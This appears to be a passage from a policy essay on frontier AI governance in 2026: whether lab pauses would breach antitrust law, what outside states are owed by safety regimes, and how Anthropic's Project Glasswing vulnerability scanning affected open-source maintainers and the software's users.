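In June 2026, Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, returned to the problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026), after Anthropic had said that it would expect to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did so too. He notes that a pause works only if the companies commit themselves, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating, and that a plaintiff would use these same actions to prove an illegal agreement.

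Safety may be a weak defense, even under the rule of reason. An American engineers' association forbade its members to bid against one another on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A three-month hold on models that have failed a nerve-agent test is narrower than a ban on price competition across a whole profession, and Felstead allows that a court might treat it more leniently, since the people at risk are mostly not customers. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

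Sharing safety findings is different from agreeing on safety terms. If one developer tells another that a certain kind of training data taught its model to make a nerve agent, the second developer can still decide for itself what to do. An agreement to release nothing before March would take that choice away from both. Felstead thinks that most joint testing and incident reporting would probably survive a challenge. But a developer that explains the flaw and adds that it has moved its launch to March has also disclosed its release plans, which are not safety information.

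The case against private agreements is strong when they limit what members may sell, but much weaker when members only pool what they know. The open-process view has most to offer in the second case, because giving a small laboratory a copy of the findings doesn't make anybody's product worse.

### What the agencies and lawyers propose

In a 2025 paper, Felstead proposes keeping this distinction and clarifying the law on both sides of it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees the rule of reason for agreements to do joint research and testing, but it excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products. He suggests a narrow exception for pauses that demonstrably reduce a risk, if the companies agree on them through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". For findings, he favors an exemption like the one Congress gave in 2015 to companies that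 share information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill with such an exemption for the risks of frontier models. The bill would let the government ask a court to stop any abuse of the exemption.

Agencies can act faster than Congress. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had published in 2000. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026, the two agencies asked the public whether they should issue new guidelines, and took comments until 24 April.

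Alden Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, asked the agencies in his comment, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, to say that they would not ordinarily challenge joint safety testing or technical standards. He would not extend this protection to bare agreements on output, or to rules that exclude rivals without a technical or investment-based reason. The second exception would help outside laboratories, because it covers a consortium that withholds its tests from them merely to keep them behind.

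Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, sounded open to new ideas but not eager. In April he told an audience that his staff discussed collaboration among AI companies "every single day" and that their core mission was still to crack down on the unlawful kind, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). At the end of June, Felstead still described new guidelines as a possibility. They would bind only the agencies, so the four subscribers could have sued even if guidelines had been in place, and so could a state's attorney general.

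The White House accord raises the same questions, because its six signatories have promised to meet regularly and settle standards. Under Abbott's approach, they could ordinarily agree on how to test a model or report an incident, but under Felstead's, they would run a serious risk by agreeing that nobody would release a model until all six had passed. Trump's signature wouldn't help them much, because the accord is voluntary and they couldn't say that the law required them to agree.

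### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Many critics think large companies want safety rules because the rules will hurt smaller ones. In October 2025, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the two sides disagreed about the nature of the technology.

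The charge came back after Amodei's essay. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicted burdens that only established, well-funded companies could meet. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) added that large firms find it easier to influence common standards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial races but noted that Anthropic was winning this one and preparing to go public. If Anthropic is ahead, it has less to fear than its rivals from a rule that slows everyone down.

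Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic will read this as a wish to stay ahead, but it also describes the only terms on which a company with shareholders is likely to slow down for long. His sincerity doesn't settle which reading is right, because the steel producers were also partly sincere about plastic tubing.

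The charge of self-interest is also a problem for people who would leave everything to public law. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers with the economist George Stigler's argument that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. If he was right, a statute may serve the large developers as well as a private pact would, or even better, because a small laboratory probably couldn't sue them for losses the statute caused.

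Legislation still has real advantages over a meeting of six chief executives, though they don't guarantee a good law. A laboratory can testify against a bill, find allies among its customers, and ask a later Congress to repeal the law. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers whose models pose little danger, and voters can ask them why if they don't.

### If nobody can slow alone

The main reply to the fourth position is that without a private agreement there may be no safety terms at all, because the public law that the position assumes as the alternative may not be passed. Anthropic has said that a company that pauses alone mostly changes who is in front. Tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute asking all laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months, but no laboratory paused.

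Suppose that two developers each have a new model ready. Each would lose $2 billion in sales if it alone delayed release for three months, but only $300 million if both delayed. Each would accept the smaller loss for the sake of safety, but not the larger. Without a delay, there is a 2 percent chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage to strangers. A joint delay would cut that chance to 1 percent, reducing the expected damage by $1 billion. It would cost the developers $600 million and their subscribers $200 million, a total of $800 million. If antitrust law forbids the developers from agreeing to delay, both release on time. The subscribers avoid the $200 million loss, but the strangers, who include every outsider discussed so far, face the extra risk.

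A court that condemned the agreement per se would never make this comparison, and a court that applied the rule of reason might not either, because it would look mainly at competition for AI models, and the strangers aren't in that market. This is a serious weakness in the idea that members owe outsiders only competition, because someone who never uses AI would benefit only remotely from a faster release but could be directly harmed by the accident.

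But the reply depends on the figures, which the developers would supply. If the delay cut the risk only to 1.5 percent, it would save strangers $500 million and cost everyone else $800 million. The reply also depends on two factual claims that looked stronger in September than by December.

The first objection to this view is that no firm can slow down alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, to January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company also set a trial waiting period of 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research the capabilities of the next. The suing subscribers say they accept decisions like these. But Amodei hoped for a year or two, and it is hard to imagine Anthropic waiting that long while its competitors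 carried on.

The second claim is that no law is coming. Trump has called the fear of AI a hoax, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving Treebeard. But the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. That may improve the chances of a bill, though Trump could veto it.

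In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moves some way toward the fourth position, outlining legislation that would let regulators block the training or release of a very capable model that lacks adequate safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which supports the subscribers' case.

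### What a waiver would need

The two sides are closer than the lawsuit suggests. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) confirms that the plaintiffs object to companies starting to coordinate without an exemption, as Altman said OpenAI could, but not to companies asking for one. The remaining question is whether an exemption can let rivals coordinate without leaving the decision to them. The version in Amodei's September essay wouldn't do that, because the government could choose not to take part in the discussions.

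Suppose three developers find that their newest models can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and they want everyone to hold back such models for 90 days. They would first need a statute, because an agency's promise not to sue wouldn't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. The statute would let them discuss the danger with a public official present, but forbid any talk of prices or customers.

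Evaluators whom the developers neither chose nor paid would then have to confirm the result before the official decided whether the pause should start. The American Conservative complains that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Accenture may do excellent work, but nobody should lose the protection of antitrust law on the word of a firm with that much money at stake. If the danger were urgent, the official could approve a two-week pause immediately and hear objections during it.

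The order would be public, except for anything that would help a poisoner, and it would lapse after 90 days unless the official found that the danger remained. It would cover any model with the dangerous capability, whoever made it, so the small laboratory could keep selling a model that passed the test. Developers could choose to wait longer. The laboratory and the subscribers could ask a court to narrow or end the order. A developer that carelessly harmed someone after the pause would still be liable, just as Amodei thinks companies should be liable for carelessness even if they have complied with regulation.

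A waiver like this is close to ordinary regulation, and a Congress willing to pass it might prefer to regulate directly. Its advantage is speed, since developers usually learn of a new danger before any official does and could bring it to someone with the power to act. It would also meet the main objection, because competitors could propose a limit but couldn't impose one. But it wouldn't help everyone who bears the risk, because people abroad couldn't vote out the government making the decision. If the official in Washington approved the pause, a hospital in Jakarta would have to wait for its model too, and if the official refused, people in Jakarta would share the danger.

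## The view that other states are owed a share in the regime

The fifth position holds that states exposed to the dangers of frontier AI should have a share in the regimes that manage them, even if none of their companies could have built the models. If an official in Washington decides what risks people in Jakarta will run, Indonesia's government has good reason to want a part in the decision, and on this view it has a right to one.

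A hypothetical country of 20 million people has little money and no frontier laboratory, but its hospitals and banks run much the same software as everyone else's. In March, the members of a regime use a powerful model to find a flaw in a common payment program. By the end of April, the program's maker has released a fix and the members have installed it. Nobody tells the country's central bank, which learns of the flaw in June, when thieves use it to empty several thousand accounts. The bank then asks the members for a share in the regime that would include earlier warnings, a say in how long members may keep a flaw secret, and access to the model for its own engineers.

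### How far justice reaches beyond the state

Thomas Nagel's answer, in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), is the most comfortable one for the members. A state forces its laws on its citizens and claims to act in their name, so every citizen can ask why the laws leave some people much better off than others. Nobody can ask this of a foreign government, because no government rules the world in everyone's name. Nagel thinks that bodies like the World Trade Organization don't change this, since they rest on deals between governments, and that relations between states involve only bargaining and humanitarian concern.

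On this view, the central bank can't complain merely that the members' banks are safer than its own. But Nagel thinks we owe everyone humanitarian help. If the flaw had threatened to shut down ventilators, the members would have had to warn the hospitals. It is less certain that empty bank accounts are serious enough to require a warning. The country would have to bargain for a say in the rules or use of the model, and it has little to offer.

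On Nagel's view, oddly, a regime that sought foreigners' approval would come closer to ruling in their name, and so to owing them justice, than one that imposed its rules without asking. Nagel may also be wrong to treat shared institutions as a condition for owing justice. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, distinguishes what makes justice due from what is needed to achieve it. If shared institutions are only a means to justice, their absence is a reason to build them, not proof that nobody owes anything.

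Andrea Sangiovanni, in *Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State* (2007), also confines duties of equality to the state, but for a different reason. He imagines that terrorists destroy a just state's power to enforce its laws, and that people keep obeying them and paying taxes anyway. He thinks they would owe one another just as much as before, because they would still provide one another with the basic collective goods, such as physical security and stable property, that everyone needs to carry out a plan of life. They owe each other a fair return for those goods, much as Klosko's citizens do for national defense. He thinks foreigners don't provide these goods in the same way.

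Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, accepts the principle but disputes the facts. In software security, the facts could well favor outsiders. If volunteers in the invented country maintain part of the payment program, or its banks report attacks that later reach Toronto, they help to protect the members' money. They could then claim something in return, and a warning seems the least they could ask for. A country that contributed nothing would have no such claim, and even a helpful one would fall far short of the kind of reciprocity that could justify equal shares.

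In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* ("No Justice Outside the State?", 2006), a reply to Nagel, Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that justice does apply outside the state, and that it can require more than charity without requiring equality. On their view, when an institution makes rules with large consequences for people who can't realistically escape them, it owes those people inclusion. It must give their interests some weight and be able to justify its decisions to them, but it needn't give them equal shares.

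This view fits the invented country best. Its hospitals can't opt out of the world's payment software, so a regime that decides how long to keep the software's flaws secret has considerable power over them. The central bank should therefore have a say in the secrecy rule, and the members should be able to explain any delay. Cohen and Sabel's view also covers the nurse in Nairobi, whom the law of standards left out because she doesn't have to obey the standard. But counting somebody's interests "for something" is vague, and a regime might claim to have done it after a token gesture. At the least, the members should be able to show that they asked how three months of secrecy would harm hospitals outside the regime, and that serious enough harm could have changed the rule. If the regime left outsiders worse off than having no regime, James's principle about trade would require more.

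### What treaty law leaves open

The members could reply by citing Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), under which a treaty gives a third state neither duties nor rights unless that state consents. Under Articles 35 and 36, a third state must accept a duty expressly in writing, but its silence is usually enough to accept a right that the parties meant to grant. So if six governments agreed by treaty to test models together, the invented country wouldn't have to follow their rules, but it couldn't demand their results either.

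This doesn't settle what private firms owe, because the article is about agreements between states. Six companies can't make a treaty, and neither the White House accord nor the Paris call is one. The article also concerns only what a treaty creates, so it doesn't cancel duties that come from elsewhere. Similarly, a contract between two builders doesn't remove their duty to avoid injuring passers-by.

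Fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for the company's conduct, because a state may not let people use its territory to cause serious damage in another. By the same reasoning, if an American laboratory's test escaped and shut down hospitals abroad, the United States might be held responsible, while the laboratory faced suits in ordinary courts. The central bank would have a harder case, because the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of the damage, and the regime's members kept quiet about a security weakness but didn't send the thieves.

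### Who could use Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it shared only with selected partners in Project Glasswing. Ireland's NCSC noted in its *Statement on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model for defensive cyber security purposes* that the model was unavailable for independent testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in software their banks relied on. No EU institution could see the findings, and European Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press for access. By early June, Anthropic had offered a place to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the two sides hadn't yet agreed on terms.

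On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for all its customers. Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and considered that bypass minor. Officials feared misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and elsewhere, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

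The US government restored access to Mythos 5 in stages, starting with US institutions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 of them were allowed to have it on 26 June. Four days later the government lifted the controls, though Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that the commerce secretary reserved the right to bring back a license requirement. In September, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA may use it only for defense and didn't get the newer version, 5.1.

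Europe obtained its access by bargaining, much as Nagel describes, and it had three advantages that the invented country lacks. Its central bank could summon the euro area's banks. OpenAI had made the Commission a rival offer of its own model while Anthropic was still under pressure, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. BNP Paribas and Mistral had also started work on a European alternative.

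A country of 20 million people might hope that Anthropic would choose partners by need, and to some extent the company does. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries and said that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such partners is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible, and the country gains whenever a partner repairs software that its hospitals use. But software that only its own hospitals run can never affect more than 20 million people, so the country will probably wait a long time for help with it.

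The June order also shows that a company can't guarantee another state a share. Anthropic could offer ENISA a place, but the US government could quickly overrule it. A company that obeys such an order has a good excuse, and the government then bears most of the responsibility for what follows. Even a government entitled to control exports should give friendly users some notice, because a hospital that relies on a model to check its code may be worse off after suddenly losing it than if it had never had it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says the process should be transparent and fair.

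### The club and the guest list

The state-owned China Daily likened Amodei's September plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" and said a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* notes that Amodei had also urged tighter curbs on Chinese developers to preserve the American lead.

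The complaint is obviously self-interested but fairly accurate, since his plan brought in authoritarian states only after the democratic companies had settled their standards. If China is supposed to follow the rules eventually, Cohen and Sabel's principle gives it a claim to comment on them before they are final. If the companies only mean to bind themselves, China has much less to complain about.

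China also differs greatly from the invented country. It has strong laboratories of its own, and on the day of the editorial its standards body published an updated safety framework in which it shared Amodei's worry about AI improving itself. China also behaves much like the clubs it criticizes. Before this year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, the Communist Party's newspaper warned of an "AI Iron Curtain", but The Straits Times' *Chinese newspaper People's Daily warns against 'Iron Curtain' in world AI* mentions a report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its own best models. In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement, though The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that none belonged to the G7 or the EU. Countries without laboratories may soon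 have to choose between clubs or pay to join both.

The Paris call, signed on 9 November, has a more varied list of members. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the names:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
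- **Research and civil society groups:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also names Japan among the first endorsers, but the other accounts don't.

The promises most useful to a state outside the regime concern warnings and liability for damage. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that signatories of the Paris Call will strengthen early warnings of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Governments also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, even when it crosses borders. That could eventually help the central bank more than a seat at a summit. But the call is not binding and sets no common limit on risk, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports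 that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks it is too weak.

Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, along with Britain, Japan and the US treasury secretary. It isn't on the list of signatories, though it could still join. Including a poor country in the meeting is a start, but it would matter more if the early warnings also reached countries that hadn't signed.

### How the Basel Committee widened its membership

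Bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Central bank governors from the Group of Ten rich countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974 and its standards have no legal force. In 1988, the committee agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their loans, weighted by risk. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the rule in some form, though only about a dozen had written it.

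The weights affected countries with no seat on the committee that set them. A bank in a member country needed $8 million of capital to lend $100 million to a Thai bank for more than a year, but only $1.6 million to lend the same sum for less than a year. Lenders therefore had a reason to keep their loans short, and short loans are easy to withdraw in a panic, as happened in Thailand in 1997. Some economists think the rule contributed to the crisis.

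Nonmembers had some voice in the Basel Committee's work. They met the committee at a conference every two years, and they could comment on drafts of its second capital agreement, which it finished in 2004. In 1997, Thailand and several other nonmembers helped to draft its core principles for supervising banks. But those principles were general, and only members decided the capital rules. Smaller countries could expect roughly the same from an AI regime that consults them on broad principles but lets only its members decide what counts as passing a safety test.

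In 2009, the committee grew from 13 countries to 27 jurisdictions, adding Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, South Africa and others. The old members expanded it because a financial crisis had begun in their own banks and they needed the large emerging economies to help contain it. The newcomers could now object to a rule before the committee adopted it, and they took part in the 2010 agreement that raised capital requirements. They also made a firmer commitment to apply the standards and to let other members review how well they did so. But members still needed specialists to make use of their seats, and most countries still had no seat.

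The comparison with Basel supports consulting outsiders early, because members who wait for a crisis before inviting them in learn too late how a rule affects others. It is less useful for deciding whether to share the model, because Basel's members were public officials rather than companies, and a capital ratio, unlike a model, can't be used to commit crimes.

### Sharing with a rival

A model that finds flaws in payment software helps both those who repair the flaws and those who use them to steal. If the members give it to a rival state for defense, that state's hackers may use it to attack the hospitals that the regime was meant to protect. Even a friendly recipient may let it leak. If each organization with access had a 0.1 percent chance of losing control of the model in a given year, independently of the others, 50 organizations would give a 5 percent chance of at least one leak,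 and 200 would give 18 percent. This risk is a better argument against sharing than the fact that the members paid for the model, because it concerns outsiders' own interests. The invented country has a claim to protection, but so do its neighbors, and sharing too widely could leave them all less safe.

The argument has limits. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so secrecy allows time to repair software but does not provide lasting safety. The danger also depends on the recipient, yet the June order treated a hospital in Belgium and a spy in Moscow alike. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust needed in a shared crisis. The argument also applies mostly to the model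 itself, which is only one of the three things the central bank requested.

The members owe even a rival a warning of serious danger. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Relations between the two countries were poor, but the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. The court based this duty partly on elementary considerations of humanity, and the duty did not extend to supplying equipment to clear the mines.

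Warnings about software need more care than warnings about mines, because a description of a flaw can show a thief where to look. The members could give the program's maker time to write a fix, and then tell every country on the same day which update to install. In the invented example, the central bank would have heard about the update in April, two months before the thefts, without learning anything about the model.

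Consultation is nearly as safe, because the members can ask China or the invented country how long a flaw should stay secret, or how much risk a test should allow, without describing any particular flaw. If they want a rule to apply worldwide, they owe other governments a hearing and reasons, as they would owe a small laboratory, but not a veto. China's government may answer in bad faith, but the members lose little by ignoring a bad argument, and China's engineers may notice something the members missed.

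The duty to share the model itself is much weaker. It depends on how badly a country needs the model, how far the members can trust that country, and whether a safer form of help would be enough. For a small country, it usually would be. The members could run the model on its hospitals' software themselves and send back the repairs. A rival would be very unlikely to let American companies read its code, and even a friendly government might hesitate, but a hospital with two computer technicians and no money may welcome the help.

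## Do shared safety regimes leave outsiders better or worse off?

A hospital that gets its software repaired for free benefits from the members' regime. If most outsiders benefit in this way, the members have a stronger case for complaining about free riders, because outsiders are enjoying something that others paid for. That complaint fails if most outsiders are worse off, and the members then have to answer for the losses they cause. The view that people who write standards owe everyone an open process depends least on whether outsiders gain or lose, since it would give the hospital a hearing even if it benefited overall.

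A total can mislead, because outsiders can gain a great deal as a group while some of them lose. A volunteer programmer who gives up her weekend to repair a flaw may make a million people safer, but she has lost the weekend and they won't pay her for it. Whether outsiders are better off also depends on the baseline, as it did for the small laboratory that was either $1.7 million worse off or $1 million better off. The evidence comes mainly from one large project, one emergency, a few laws and a mathematical model, and each concerns a different group of people.

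### Project Glasswing and its partners

In April 2026, eleven launch partners got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists them as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Beyond those credits, it charged $25 per million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. At those prices, a scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would have cost $3,750. Many small companies could have paid that, but only those Anthropic had admitted could buy a scan.

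The Linux Foundation took part in Project Glasswing partly on behalf of open-source maintainers, who look after code that anyone may read, use and change. Its chief executive, Zemlin (2026), wrote in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that the project would give maintainers its tools for free. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security groups, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

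In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, bringing the total to roughly 200 partners. Each new partner had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced tools of this kind.

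### What Mythos found and how much got repaired

The partners mostly repair their own code. Outsiders have more at stake in the open-source code that Anthropic itself scanned, because almost any hospital or bank may be running it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos estimated that they contained 23,019 vulnerabilities, 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

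Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 findings. They found that 90.6 percent of those were real and 62.4 percent deserved the high or critical rating. If the same share of the unchecked findings deserve that rating, the 6,202 include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. But the share may well be different, because Anthropic chose which findings to check first. All of these figures are Anthropic's own, although it hired outsiders to do most of the checking.

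Openwall (2026), which runs a security mailing list, recorded how many reports had reached maintainers by the same date. Anthropic (2026) gives the corresponding counts for November on its public dashboard:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
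| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

The November column also covers other Claude models. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. The share of reports patched doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of unpatched reports grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

Not all of those 4,500 need a patch. By November, the outside firms had judged 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The company also lowered three of its totals in November after finding that it had reported many flaws more than once. Its count of patches may be too low, however, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

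Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, is more critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the 629 patches on its dashboard. Anthropic withholds details from the ledger until a set period after each report, which might explain some of the gap, but the ledger is what outsiders can examine. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* (2026) had already counted 202 fixes there in September, so by Garrity's measure, repairs had almost stopped.

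Other projects also see few of their reported bugs fixed. *Issues found*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 open-source codebases, and maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23 percent. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint whose authors include staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that between 5 and 26 percent of flaws reported in bulk to outside maintainers had been fixed. Glasswing's 12 percent is therefore not unusual, and it doesn't by itself show that Anthropic handled the reports badly.

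### The work that falls on maintainers

Much of the internet depends on curl, a program for transferring data. In late October, one of its maintainers signed it up for Anthropic's new scanning service. On 5 November, an automated email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes what happened next in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

The team confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. Following the advice in the last report would have introduced the flaw it described. The team worked hard for several days to reach these verdicts, and 11 bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote. He thinks the reports are high quality but classify bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. If the findings stay this trivial, he says, it would be reasonable for curl to reconsider taking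 part.

This is hard to call a loss imposed on curl, because the project asked for the scan, which found 41 real problems. Stenberg thinks somebody else with a good model would probably have found them if Anthropic hadn't. The burden is still real, and curl can bear it better than most projects. According to Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, 11 of 23 critical open-source projects in one survey had only one or two maintainers, who mostly earned little or nothing for the work.

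Many open-source maintainers are getting security reports they never asked for. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, now gets roughly 70 security messages a month, up from about nine. Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. In *curl summer of bliss*, the curl project announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports during July 2026. These reports come from all over the world, so Anthropic is responsible for only some of the burden. But the company acknowledged in May that several maintainers were short of time and that some had asked it to slow down.

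CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects, says in *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) that checking a report can take hours or days, even if the report turns out to be trivial. If each of Anthropic's 5,087 reports took one eight-hour day, checking them all would occupy 20 people for a year. At $100 an hour, that would cost $4.1 million before any repairs, slightly more than the $4 million Anthropic donated. At two hours each, it would cost only about $1 million. The donations also went to foundations, not to maintainers in proportion to the reports they received.

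The quality of a report also affects how much work it creates for maintainers. A report often comes with a reproducer, a piece of code or a set of steps that should make the bug appear. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) found that maintainers rejected 23.53 percent of reproducers written by AI and 5.14 percent of the rest. Anthropic's use of outside firms to check reports should help, but by November it was sending most of its reports without that check, sometimes because maintainers had asked for everything it had.

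Other companies are now offering to help with repairs. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) describes a $5 billion effort by IBM and Red Hat, involving 20,000 engineers, and a $50 million commitment by the security company Chainguard. Neither IBM nor Chainguard was a launch partner in Glasswing. If they follow through, maintainers may be better off than before, though partly at the expense of companies that didn't create the surge.

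Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* puts more of the responsibility on the developers of the models, and warns that finding flaws will likely not make software safer unless someone attends to the projects' ability to respond. That seems right, and members could reduce the projects' work with fairly little effort by sending a tested patch with each report. Some of the patches suggested to curl were almost exactly what the team needed, but more often a person had to read the long report and write the fix.

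### Whether the software's users are safer

A patch protects a hospital only once the hospital installs it. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes a study of Glasswing in which the security company Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report and a working fix inside a business. Companies have to test patches before installing them because a repair in one place can break something in another.

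Glasswing hasn't visibly shortened the time between reporting a vulnerability and fixing it. Lbath and colleagues examined about 1,400 coordinated disclosures, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and allows time for a fix. The median time from report to fix has been between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016, including 2026. Meanwhile, the number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities has risen to 2.3 times its 2025 level. Only 2.4 to 2.8 percent of this year's records credit an AI system, so one can't simply attribute the increase to Mythos, although finders may often not credit their tools.

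Partners seem to repair their code faster than outsiders do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Anthropic says that business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a public model. It puts the average time to patch serious open-source flaws found by Mythos at two weeks, but this presumably covers only the flaws that have been patched. In May, 455 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

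None of this proves that membership speeds up repairs. A company can order its own engineers to fix its own code, and Anthropic says this explains much of why businesses fix code faster than volunteers. The 2,100 patches didn't require Mythos. To isolate the effect of membership, one would have to compare similar projects with and without access.

Outsiders were supposed to benefit mainly from having time to fix vulnerabilities before criminals had a similar model. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about eight months on twelve security benchmarks. But in August, only four months after Glasswing began, the open-weight GLM 5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one test of attacks on web browsers.

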